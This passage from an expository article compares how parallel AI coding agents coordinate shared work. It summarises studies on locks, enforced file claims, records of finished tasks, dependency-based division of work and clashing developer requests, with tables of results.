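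One difference is that git enforced the lock in the compiler project, rejecting a second claim whatever the agent intended. Cursor's first design relied on the agents to follow the locking procedure correctly, and they often didn't. But when Cursor's software began to reject outdated changes, the agents still avoided hard tasks, so better enforcement would have saved time without getting them to take on harder work.

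The locks also covered different amounts of work. In the compiler project, each lock covered one task, so an agent that found a task locked could immediately start on another. Cursor's lock covered the list of everyone's tasks, so an agent that held it too long made all the others wait.

The largest difference may be how easily the work could be divided. The compiler's tests provided hundreds of separate jobs, each with a clear end. The browser's parts had to fit together, and the agents had no test suite they could use to decide what to do next. When the compiler agents reached a task they couldn't divide, they got stuck even though their locks still worked. Carlini then divided the task himself, as Cursor's planners did for their workers. He had already done part of an orchestrator's job by designing the tests before the agents started.

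The rate of work also affects whether a central check is practical. If each compiler session ended in one merge, the team produced about six merges an hour, and a five-minute check on each would run for half of every hour. At Cursor's peak, the same check would have needed more than 80 hours of running time for every hour of work.

### Testing enforced claims and shared records

In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) tested whether software should enforce agents' claims to files. Two coding agents edited a shared set of files, and software merged simultaneous edits character by character. In one version, the agents announced in free text which files they were taking. In the other, they claimed files with a tool that returned an error if the other agent already held the file.

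One of the two free-text runs failed because both agents announced their claims at the same moment and neither noticed the conflict. All seven runs with the tool succeeded. The failure was another case of check-then-act, but nine runs are far too few to prove much. If the one failure had been equally likely in any of them, it would have occurred in a free-text run 22 per cent of the time.

A larger test had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a financial ledger. A language model scored the quality of the code from 0 to 1, with these average results:

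| Arrangement | Score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents in separate copies, combined at the end | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents sharing files | 0.575 | 11 |
| The same, with instructions to coordinate | 0.588 | 7 |
| The same, with tools for claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 |

Two agents in separate copies did worse than one agent because the software that combined their work kept only the later version when both had written the same file. The difference between the agents in separate copies and the agents with all the tools is too large to be chance, but the gain of 0.081 from adding the tools to the instructions could be chance. The pairs used about twice as much computation as the single agent. Adding more agents to the full arrangement lowered the score to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

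The tool could refuse a claim but could not stop an agent from editing a file it hadn't claimed. Cho and Lee consider this an advantage because in two of the six runs they examined, an agent fixed a bug in the other agent's file. A strict lock would have prevented these repairs. The same freedom would be dangerous if the limit protected money or private data instead of the division of labour.

If agents choose at random among K files, the chance that at least two of n agents pick the same one is

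1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (n − 1)/K).

Cho and Lee put the chance that two agents choosing among five files pick the same one at 0.20. With 16 agents and 300 failing tests, the chance that at least two pick the same test is about 0.33. With the Linux kernel, there is only one task, so a clash is certain. The formula probably underestimates how often the compiler agents clashed, because copies of one model tend to find the same task obvious. When claims on tasks are enforced, agents can still pick the same task, but the one that loses only has to choose again.

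Locks don't prevent agents from repeating finished work. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, simulated 32 agents that chose tasks from a common pool:

| What the agents had | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 2.33 |
| Locks | 64% | 3.84 |
| Locks and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

A lock prevents two agents from doing a task at the same time, but after the first agent finishes and releases the lock, the second can take it and repeat the task. In the compiler project, every agent could tell from a passing test that a task was done.

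Sarkar's agents were simple programs, not language models, and the tasks had no content. The zero follows almost directly from the design, because the simulated agents always consulted the record and obeyed it. Language-model agents may do neither. The simulation is good evidence that locks alone aren't enough, but it doesn't show how well language-model agents would do with both locks and a record.

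### Dividing work along its dependencies

Carlini's remedy for the kernel suggests that a better division of the work can make parallel agents useful. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, tested this idea with a system that divides a software project before the agents start. A language model first outlines which files the project needs and which of them use one another. The system then looks for groups of files that minimise

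T = W + α × C,

where W is the time taken by the longest chain of work that has to happen in order, C is the cost of passing information between agents, and α says how much weight that cost gets.

Suppose a project has four files, A to D, that take ten minutes each. B uses A, and D uses C. Each of these links adds five minutes if the two files go to different agents, and α is 1.

| Division | W | C | T |
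|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes everything | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| A and B together, C and D together | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A and C together, B and D together | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| One agent per file | 20 | 10 | 30 |

In the third division, the second agent has to wait for A before it can write B, and for C before it can write D. Two agents with this division do no better than one. Four agents do worse than two agents with the right division, because B and D still have to wait for A and C.

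Real projects also contain a few files that almost everything uses, such as a list of shared constants. The system gives each of these to a separate agent so that these files don't hold up any group. It puts the files that depend on many others into one group, which comes near the end.

Yang and colleagues tried this on 28 projects. Compared with writing the files one after another, it raised the share of tests passed on ten small projects from 56.8 to 68.1 per cent, was 1.81 times as fast and cost 28 per cent less. On 18 larger projects, they report a 14.0 per cent higher pass rate, 2.10 times the speed and a 35 per cent lower cost. Just giving agents separate files made the work there 1.56 times as fast but 60 per cent more expensive. Claude Code's agent teams were the fastest but wrote worse code than the sequential version.

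This result supports the explanation that dividing the work well matters more than running many agents at once. The system decides centrally which agent writes what, and after the files are written, a leader agent runs the tests and sends each failure to the agent responsible. The result is therefore not evidence that agents can do without a centre, although nobody has to approve their individual steps.

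### When two tasks can't be separated

Sometimes no planner sees all the tasks, for instance when two developers each send their own agent to work on the same code. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of requests to study this in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In 85 of the pairs, the requests clash. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants it in descending order. Each agent replaces the same line of code with a version that meets only its own developer's request, although one line could meet both. In the other 70 pairs, the requests have to fit together, as when one agent writes a function and the other writes code that uses it.

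The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, on 85 pairs of both kinds. The last column gives the cost for clashing requests, relative to a single agent handling both.

| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Requests that must fit together | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent gets both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| An orchestrator delegates each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
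| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, with messages and set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

When two agents worked at once on clashing requests, 58 per cent of the failures came from conflicts between their changes rather than bad programming. Each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two passed both sets. Invariant confluence describes this failure, in which two valid changes merge into an invalid result. For requests that had to fit together, 53 per cent of failures came from edits that merged cleanly but used different names or data formats.

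Agents that took turns recovered most of the loss without an orchestrator. In six further configurations with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the average success rate on clashing requests was 60 per cent when agents took turns and 46 per cent with an orchestrator. It was 19 per cent when agents worked at the same time, unaware of each other.

When agents took turns working on conflicting requests, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23 per cent of hand-offs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made this more common, because they often mistook another agent's edits for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced them.

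Messages helped less than one might expect. Agents generally wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late or not at all, or didn't carry out the design they had agreed on. Some pairs agreed on a correct design but still failed because each agent left the merging to the other or because small style differences caused a conflict. Telling each agent what the other had to do raised the success rate much more. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's warning applies here, since the agents that knew both requests had more information as well as a way to talk. They were also told to solve both problems together, so each may have done the whole job, which would explain the high cost.

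Mediratta and colleagues selected pairs of requests that interact, so their results don't show how often agents collide in an ordinary codebase. *Claim Plane* (2026) cites a similar penalty from CooperBench, a set of more than 600 collaborative coding tasks.

Taking turns becomes slow in larger groups, especially when each job is long. Agents whose tasks don't interact could safely work at the same time, but someone has to find out which those are. If agents claimed files, they could see when two of them wanted to edit the same file, but they would miss conflicts like the earlier one over the renamed function.
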